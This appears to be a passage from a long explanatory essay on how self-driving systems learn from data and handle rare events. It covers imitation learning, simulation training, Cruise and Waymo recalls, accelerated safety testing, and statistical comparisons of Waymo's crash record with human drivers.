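extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert drives from then on. Each of the T steps adds at most u times the chance of a mistake, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the drive. In most lanes a good driver can correct a small swerve within a second or two, and u is small. On a cliff road one wrong action may end the trip. In that case u can be as large as T, and the square returns.

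Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, where a crash does no harm. The method is harder to use with a car, because somebody has to let a half-trained model drive. A supervised fleet comes fairly close to doing this. When an owner takes over from Tesla's software, the recording shows a situation the software got into and how a person responded. Shadow mode can't supply this, because a human is steering and the car never reaches the places where the software would have taken it. A mile driven by the software under supervision can therefore teach a model something that a mile driven by a human can't, though the recording contains no human action for the seconds before the takeover.

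The data needed to copy an expert may not have to grow with the square of the task's length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra studied models trained, like language models, to give a high probability to the expert's actions. They proved that the data required grows only in proportion to the task's length, even if no expert corrects the model as it acts, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the model can represent the expert's behaviour. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copying did not get worse as tasks got longer.

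Human drivers don't meet the first condition, since two drivers may pass the same obstacle on different sides. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary like this, error can again grow with the square of the drive's length unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The second condition fails whenever the driver can see something that the model can't. Still, Waymo and Cruise trained their networks to assign high probability to what the human driver did, while NVIDIA trained its network to minimize the distance between its output and the driver's. This difference may partly explain why Waymo's closed-loop results kept improving, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

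Waymo had run into the limits of copying human drivers years earlier. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network on about 30 million examples from some 60 days of continuous driving. Although the network worked from a simplified overhead picture of the road and didn't have to interpret camera images, the researchers found that 30 million examples were not enough for complex situations.

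ChauffeurNet altered existing recordings instead of collecting more. It moved the car out of position partway through a stretch of good driving, then drew a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. This gave the network examples of recovering from mistakes the driver hadn't made, at almost no cost compared with sending out more drivers. Some of the altered drives ended in a collision or left the road, and added penalties for both taught the network to avoid them. The network went on to drive a real car.

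### Learning by trial in simulation

A simulator can supply both the expert and the mistakes for it to correct. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built one that shows the world as plain boxes and strips, so it can simulate 50,000 steps of driving a second on a single graphics processor. A small "teacher" network, given the exact positions of everything around it, first learned by reinforcement learning, practising against copies of itself for 25 billion steps. Its rewards and penalties covered things such as comfort and collisions. A larger "student" network then learned from images using DAgger, with the teacher correcting it. The student controlled every vehicle in the scene, so the traffic changed as it improved. Finally, the researchers retrained the part that interprets images to work with real camera footage.

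They also trained the same student network by plain copying. That version stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the student that received corrections in its own traffic kept improving. On a separate simulator built from real street scenes, the copying network scored 18.6 out of 100, DAgger with one learning car scored 30.1, and the full method scored 33.2. Rowe and colleagues argue that copying's weaknesses are built in and "do not disappear merely from collecting more data".

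On the hardest scenes, however, where other cars try to cause a crash, their method scored 21.6 and a network trained on human driving scored 32.5. The researchers found that the human-trained network tended to drive fast and outran the attackers, while theirs yielded and got stuck. Over the whole test, the human-trained network hit things at an average of 5.3 metres a second, compared with 2.0 for theirs. Which of the two drives better depends on how much weight the score gives to safety.

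*DriveZero* (Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the electric-car division of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, takes the same idea further. It turned 922,703 recorded scenes into small simulated worlds and ran almost 200,000 of them at once on 96 graphics processors. It used the human driver's actions only to set the starting point and the destination. Training took 21 hours and covered roughly 330 years of simulated driving. Tesla's fleet drives more than that in a day, by Elluswamy's figure, but each simulated car had to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

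On three standard sets of test scenes in which the surrounding traffic moved as recorded, the trained driver scored 95.2, 90.0 and 94.5 out of 100, while a replay of the original human driving scored 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0. The trained driver's lead was far bigger when other cars could react, but that comparison is unfair because the replayed driving can't respond to them. The scores also reward much the same things as the training did, including progress, comfort and avoiding collisions, so a human who stopped to let somebody cross might lose points for being slow.

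A smaller experiment in *DriveZero* shows that the advantage came from demonstrating routes the human drivers hadn't taken. A camera-based network scored 93.9 when trained on the human drivers' paths and 93.6 when trained on the simulated driver's paths. The score rose to 94.4 only when the researchers also changed the destination, so that the simulated driver showed, for example, how to turn left at a junction where the human had gone straight on. Recordings don't include these alternatives, because each driver took only one route.

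Xiaomi has put the driver trained in simulation, after retraining it on the company's own recordings, into a small number of real cars. It has published a video of one in heavy city traffic, but no failure rates. Both methods still need recordings, but for a different purpose. Fleet recordings supply the street layouts and traffic from which simulated drives begin, and the camera images that connect the simulated world to the real one. Anything the simulator leaves out has to come from another source. Rowe's simulator has no debris, unusual obstacles or bad weather, so a network can practise in it for billions of steps without encountering any of them.

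## Rare events that fleets seldom record

Fleets seldom record events such as floods or fallen cargo because each is rare, but there are so many kinds of strange situation that a car that drives far enough keeps encountering them. People in the industry call this the long tail, after a graph that ranks situations by how common they are, with a few tall bars at one end and thousands of tiny ones trailing off.

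Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation and each occurs once every ten billion miles on average. A car would then meet one of them about every ten million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 270 million miles by mid-2026, so they would have met about 27 such situations, nearly all of different kinds, and missed the other 970 or so kinds. Tesla's fleet, which drives 29 million supervised miles a day, would meet roughly 650 of the kinds at least once in a year and miss the other 350.

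A failure as rare as the one with the motorcyclist lying in the road barely changes the average error, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Collisions fell as the loss fell in Cruise's experiments, but experiments like these can measure only errors that appear fairly often in the data.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the real problem is rarity. Dangerous moments would be hard to learn from even if there were only a few kinds, because nearly all recorded driving contains almost no information about them. In perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods for unbalanced data, such as giving rare examples more weight, generally work for ratios below a thousand to one.

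Their argument rests on how a network learns. At each step, training takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how the network's parameters should change, and averages the results. This average is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal ones, whose contributions cancel out on average, and critical ones, whose contributions don't. If ρ is the share of critical examples, then under their assumptions

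variance of the estimate from all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the estimate from critical examples only

If ten of ten million clips are critical, ρ is one in a million. Suppose each critical clip pushes some parameter by 1 in the right direction, for a total of 10, and every clip also adds random noise of about 1, up or down. Noise from independent clips grows with the square root of their number, so all ten million produce noise of about 3,200, too much for the push of 10 to be detectable. The ten critical clips alone produce noise of about 3, well below their combined push.

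Liu and Feng write that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros, so that one in a million counts as six. Making an event ten times rarer therefore makes the bound only ten times larger. The theorem assumes that normal clips contribute nothing to handling critical ones, which is too strict for driving. A network that has learned to track cyclists in ordinary traffic has already learned some of what it needs to handle a cyclist who falls off. Liu and Feng accept that this assumption holds only roughly in practice.

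One response is to train only on the critical clips, which triggers are meant to find. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warned that a collection of crashes would not be enough for this. Training also needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash, because crashes contain no examples of what works. Most of a crash recording may also show ordinary driving, before anyone does something dangerous.

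### How often a fleet meets a rare event

An event that happens once in ten million miles would occur about three times a day in Tesla's fleet, and would have occurred about 27 times in all of Waymo's 270 million miles. The table repeats this calculation for rarer events and shows how many would be recorded if a trigger caught one in ten.

| Event happens once in | Tesla's fleet, cases a year | Of which the trigger saves | Waymo's driverless cars, cases in total | Of which the trigger saves |
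|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 1,060 | 106 | 27 | 3 |
| 100 million miles | 106 | 11 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 billion miles | 11 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The middle row is roughly the rate of fatal crashes with human drivers. Even the better figures overstate how well the trigger works, because they leave out false alarms. If it also fires by mistake once every 1,000 miles, Tesla's cars upload 29,000 useless clips a day, and only one saved clip in 100,000 shows the event that engineers wanted, so a person or another program has to find it.

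The search for rare errors also slows down as the software becomes more reliable. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, so engineers can collect 20 examples of an error that happens once in a million miles in five weeks. If they make the error ten times rarer, the next 20 examples take about a year. After another tenfold improvement, 20 examples take almost ten years, and by then the company will have replaced the software many times.

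Large fleets can help with part of this problem. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles. A driver would meet an event that happens once in that distance about once in a lifetime, but Waymo's cars would meet it five or six times a week and Tesla's about 40 times a day. A driver who learns from a narrow escape can't pass the skill on, whereas a company can install a retrained network in every car it runs. Near misses are also much more common than crashes, so a fleet can collect useful data about a kind of accident it has never had.

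Experience has partly confirmed this. Liu and Feng wrote in 2024 that no level 4 cars were commercially available because of the safety gap, and Waymo has driven most of its driverless miles since then.

However, people must rely on something other than experience to handle rare events. By the same arithmetic, a driver has about a 7% chance of ever meeting a particular once-in-ten-million-miles event, so most drivers who meet one have never met it before. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. A fleet's many cases make up for a weakness in how networks learn, so a method without that weakness would need fewer of them.

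Recent recalls and investigations give some idea of how often failures result from a lack of recordings. They are a biased sample for this purpose because they omit the failures that a company's data has already prevented, but they do show what kinds of problem remain.

### The pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour, while pulling over.

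Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed that November. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and its normal response to a side collision was to pull over out of traffic. Cruise updated 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind. It estimated that the old software could have caused a similar event once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

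Cruise's driverless cars had covered about five million miles by then. On that estimate, the company's recordings would most likely have contained no earlier case, however good its triggers were. A fleet of Tesla's size might have had such a crash within days, but a human would have been driving and would have got out to look. Engineers could have found the fault by staging the crash in a simulator or with a dummy, if they had thought to test for it.

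A simple rule would have prevented the dragging. After hitting anything that might be a person, the car should stay where it is until somebody has checked. The rule would also leave more cars standing in the road after harmless bumps, which is presumably why the software tried to pull over.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the car passed in front of the bus, near children getting off, and then down its whole left side past the stop arm.

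Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a combination of two parts of the software, neither of which caused it alone. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release from August 2025 then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. After the fix, staying still for a school bus with its signals on in effect takes priority over getting out of anyone's way.

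More footage of school buses would have done little to prevent the fault, because a software update introduced it. School buses are also common, and the Austin school district alone runs 519. A closed-loop test of the new release with a stopped bus might have caught the error if it included whatever made the software classify the car as being in the way. The fleet did help Waymo notice the problem. Monitoring picked up an early case on 22 September, and by October engineers had noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause.

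The software update reached every affected car by 17 November, but the violations continued. In early December the Austin district tried to fix the problem with more data, lending Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. The district's head of transport said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that there were another two or three violations afterwards. The trial was small and had none of the traffic that surrounds a bus on the road. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

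One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a worker in Michigan answered no. The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The new rule did not prevent this, because the car acted on a wrong answer about the signals.

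Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Education Week (2026) cites a survey-based estimate that drivers in the United States break school bus laws 42 million times a year, and Austin's cameras record over 7,000 violations annually. A network that copies recorded traffic around school buses therefore has many illegal passes to copy. Collecting ten times as much of this traffic would add ten times as many violations unless engineers filtered them out, and they would still need the rule to identify which examples to remove.

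In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents came after the date on which Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

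### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could largely handle junctions without working lights. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first, a precaution left over from when the fleet was small.

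A small increase in such requests can cause a long queue. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally get 5. If an outage raises the rate to 15, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, many of them in junctions, and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. The stationary cars hold up other Waymos, which then spend longer in the blacked-out area.

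City officials later obtained Waymo's figures, which show nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once, though some accounts give the 1,600 as the number of cars. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. One city employee spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, adds that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. It also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

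Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society makes a related criticism, that Waymo may treat each car as independent when it is part of a larger system. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first.

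Recordings of more dark junctions might have raised the software's confidence enough to reduce its requests for help. But each recording covers one car at one junction, and the rare event that day was hundreds of cars requesting help at the same time. A load test of the remote assistance system could have exposed the weakness without any driving data. Waymo has since added a way to notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that its cars can cross dark junctions without requesting help.

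### A flooded road

The flood that led to Waymo's next big recall is a better example of what Waymo might have learned from recordings. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road where the water was too deep to drive through. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), again in Waymo's own account, records that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

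Perception had therefore worked, at least in part, and the error was in the decision. Footage of drivers encountering floods could help with such decisions, but it is scarce and hard to interpret. A camera image shows the water's surface but not its depth, so two similar images may need opposite responses. Drivers also misjudge floods, so their choices aren't reliable examples to copy. A strict rule to stop at any standing water would leave cars stationary on fast roads after ordinary rain.

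On the same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that might flood. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and in May the company was still working on a permanent remedy. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way protects passengers immediately and requires no training data, but the cars then collect less experience of the conditions they can't yet handle.

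### Searching for rare events and generating them

The failures above suggest several ways to get data on rare events without waiting for fleets to drive more miles. The cheapest is to search what a fleet has already recorded, as Motional and Mobileye do. This works well if the event is in the archive and engineers, or a tool like Meteor, can describe it. Neither condition held for the Cruise crash. Liu and Feng add that no theory yet guides the use of rare-event data, and that the literature contains no details of how Tesla's shadow mode selects cases.

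Companies can also generate scenes that no car has recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that produces camera images and lidar readings. It can start from a real recording and generate new images when the simulated car takes a different course. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D surroundings. Waymo's examples of events that are almost impossible to record in quantity include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

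The model learned about elephants from the huge and varied collection of videos on which DeepMind trained Genie. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo says this lets it explore situations that its fleet has never directly observed. If this works as described, other people's videos provide some of the data that, on the data view, would come from a fleet.

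Training on generated floods helps only if the simulated car loses its grip at about the depth where a real one would, however convincing the floods look. If the generator makes most deep water look shallow, the network learns to drive into it. Somebody also has to ask for the right scene. A world model that shows the road from one car would not have revealed the queue for remote assistance in San Francisco, because the queue was in an office rather than on the road.

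Another option is to improve the software's reasoning so that it handles rare events more as people do. Liu and Feng see promise in vision-language models, which can draw on general knowledge where driving data is lacking, but warn that these models still sometimes make things up.

Finally, a car can avoid some dangerous situations by driving defensively or using roadside sensors. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA, which is investigating, says Waymo reported minor injuries. A sensor on a lamp post might have detected the child before the car could. But Liu and Feng caution that many systems for sharing such information make decisions worse, because combining the extra data adds complexity and delay.

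### Concentrated testing

Feng and Liu have also worked on how to measure a car's crash rate without driving it for hundreds of millions of miles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made dangerous moments much more common in the test and then corrected for this in the results. The surrounding traffic behaves normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments another car does something hazardous, such as cutting in sharply.

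The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Each crash counts with a weight

W = P / q

where P is the probability of that sequence of events in normal traffic and q is its probability in the test. Suppose that a sharp cut-in normally happens in one test drive out of 10,000, and the researchers raise this to one in ten. W is then one thousandth. If 10,000 drives produce 50 crashes after cut-ins, these count as 0.05 of a crash, or one for every 200,000 drives in normal traffic. Finding 50 crashes without the change would have taken ten million drives.

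The hard part is choosing when the other cars should drive dangerously, and here the researchers faced the curse of rarity too. In a preliminary experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train the eight nearest cars to cause crashes, with a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. The network made no progress because almost every moment of every drive was uneventful. The researchers then deleted the moments with no real chance of a crash in the next second or so, which removed 99.3% of the steps, and joined up the rest. The same network learned to cause crashes when trained on this condensed version, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. Mcity, the university's test centre, gives a driver running a red light as an example of the moments the method keeps.

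In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the test car crashed about once in six million drives in normal traffic and once in 310 in the concentrated version. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the team needed 190 million normal drives (about 76 million km) but only 91,000 concentrated ones (about 36,000 km), or about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the 20,000-fold rise in crash frequency because the concentrated crashes carry unequal weights, so the team needed almost 300 of them to match the precision of 30 ordinary ones. A simulation of a German roundabout gave a similar speed-up, and the researchers report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments.

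Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two closed tracks in Michigan, while a simulator supplied the traffic around it. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, so the experiment shows that the method works with a physical vehicle but not how a commercial robotaxi would score. The method measures crashes but doesn't by itself prevent them. They left training on the generated near misses to later work.

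Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same answer as testing in their simulated normal traffic. They built that traffic from recordings of real drivers, and any mistake in it carries over into the result. If sharp cut-ins are really five times as common as in the simulator, P is five times too small, and the test understates the crashes they cause by the same factor. Liu and Feng acknowledge that such errors can mislead developers in either direction. The errors are also hard to rule out, because estimating how often drivers do something very rare takes many recordings, which were scarce to begin with. No choice of weights can add an event that has zero probability in the simulated traffic, such as a pedestrian thrown from the front of one car into the path of another.

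## How safety is shown, and why training data does not show it

Concentrated testing needs fewer miles because it relies on simulated traffic. The direct way to find out how often a driverless car crashes is to put it on real roads with nobody at the wheel and count the crashes. Companies measure both this evidence and training data in miles, so it is easy to mistake a large amount of one for a large amount of the other.

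The most useful recordings for training show unusual situations and can come from human drivers or a simulator, which makes them poor evidence of safety. A recording of a person driving past a cyclist doesn't show what the software would have done. Tesla picked its million clips because its sensors had disagreed or because engineers expected trouble, so a model's error rate on those clips is not its error rate on the road. A clip is also no longer a fair test of a model that has trained on it.

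To show that a car is safe, a company needs miles driven by the software it plans to release, on the roads where the car will operate, with nobody correcting it. Recordings of people driving don't count toward these miles, no matter how many the company has.

### The RAND calculation

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

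Let r be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below r, a company must have driven so far that cars with a rate of r would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

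To show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A fleet fails this test if it has a single death in 275 million miles. Even cars with a fifth of the death rate of human-driven cars would have a 45% chance of failing.

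The company must drive many more miles to estimate the rate itself. A count of x deaths has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√x. For that margin to be no more than 20% of x, x must be at least about 96, and at the human rate it takes 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the figures for injuries and for all crashes.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
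|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileage in the last row, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a 5% reduction in deaths, the required total is 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes while the company is testing. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars got better.

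Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates about 70 times faster. That is why most of the evidence on driverless cars in 2026 concerns injuries.

### What a software update does to old evidence

The formula assumes the same driver covers all n miles, but companies change the software every few weeks or months. If Waymo drives 4 million miles a week and keeps a release for six weeks, that release covers 24 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, 3/n gives an upper limit of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate.

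*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Philip Koopman's proposal that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a car with a good record could later become "a death machine because of bad software". Henry Liu, who heads Mcity, similarly objected to combining the records of versions 1.0 to 3.0. The worry is realistic, since one release led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

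But restarting the safety record with each release discards too much evidence, because a new release usually has a lot in common with the old one and the same company approves it by the same process. Waymo argues that its combined record across releases is a check on that process, and points out that studies of automatic emergency braking combine data from different manufacturers' systems.

Waymo's published results offer some support. At the end of 2025, after 170 million driverless miles, the company reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Six months and another 100 million miles later, the figure was still 82%, so the releases in between must have performed about as well as the earlier ones. This is reassuring about common kinds of crash, but less so about faults like the school bus one, because an illegal pass doesn't count in these figures unless somebody gets hurt. New sensors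 or a move to faster roads would also be a bigger change than an ordinary update.

### Waymo's record

In September 2026, Waymo published results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are per million miles.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
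| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with injuries, compared with the 1,024 expected from the benchmark. They had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Luck can't explain differences this large over so many miles. If the conclusion is wrong, the error must be in how Waymo chose its benchmark or counted its crashes.

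Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense districts. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of crashes with injuries. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two outcomes in the table.

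Crash rates also depend on the unit, and Waymo counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Nationally, there are 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a typical crash involves about two vehicles. A robotaxi company records every crash that one of its cars is in, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look nearly twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with 1.9.

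Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. This rule can exclude crashes for which a Waymo is responsible. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that, in October 2025, took a wrong route onto a freeway it was not cleared to use and stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. After two minutes, an SUV swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's rule excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo.

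This was one of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 others, somebody hit a stationary Waymo from another direction or ran into a moving one. The collision with the child in Santa Monica was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit a person or vehicle and might share the blame. This information comes from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA, which give the company's side of each event.

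Waymo's totals have the same pattern. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. It predicts 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes. A car can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it, but braking unnecessarily can make such crashes more likely. Understanding AI found a couple of cases in which a Waymo may have done that.

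### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked Waymo's record with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removed minor crashes from the driverless count instead of raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes.

They started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or it was not really a crash, as when a parking gate came down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. They treated every "maybe" as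 a yes, which counts against the driverless cars.

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. The table compares its rate with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways.

| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
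| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

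Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues included drivers across an urban area that takes in Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busy streets where its taxis mostly drive. The institute's benchmark therefore probably understates how often human drivers have injury crashes on those streets. Even so, the institute found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer in Waymo's own figures.

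The institute's analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage data from Waymo and partly redacted crash descriptions from the companies. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

### Slow streets, empty cars and remote help

Liu's main objection to the comparison is that Waymo has mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Consistent with that, almost half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's figures were on roads with limits of 25 or below, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for the district but not for the speed limit or the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage in that much detail. So the results apply to streets in a few mostly dry cities. They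 give no information about snow and very little about freeways.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Four-fifths of the crashes with an empty car caused only property damage, compared with just over half of those with an occupied one. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags go off are down by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply, but empty cars still have some effect on the figures. In the institute's data, crashes with injuries were down 81%, while crashes without injuries were down 63%.

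Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't claim its car is safe without disclosing how much help it gets from remote staff. Passengers may not need this information, since the crash rate covers the whole service, remote staff included. But it is important for judging how good the software is, and whether the safety record will hold when each remote worker has more cars to look after.

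Using the average driver as the standard means including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below that average "does not mean" that a driverless service is safe. Koopman would also rather measure deaths per person than per mile, because cheap and pleasant taxis may lead people to travel more. On present figures, with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the extra travel cancelled the benefit.

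### What 271 million miles show about deaths

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but its record includes deaths. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's fault. In one, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo as it turned into a car park, and was thrown in front of another car.

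Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category, but it reports 55 fewer crashes with death or serious injury than the benchmark predicts, a 95% reduction. This works out at 3 crashes where 58 were expected. The number of fatal crashes up to June is therefore two, or three if somebody died in the remaining crash. This assumes that Waymo got the police report for every such crash, since it leaves out those without one. The figures also end before a death in Dallas that August. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car had knocked the man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

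For a fair comparison, the human figure should also count vehicles in fatal crashes. In the institute's data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, there would be a 6% chance of two or fewer being in fatal crashes and a 15% chance of three or fewer. The record therefore favours Waymo, but it falls just short of the usual 95% standard if the count is two, and further short if it is three.

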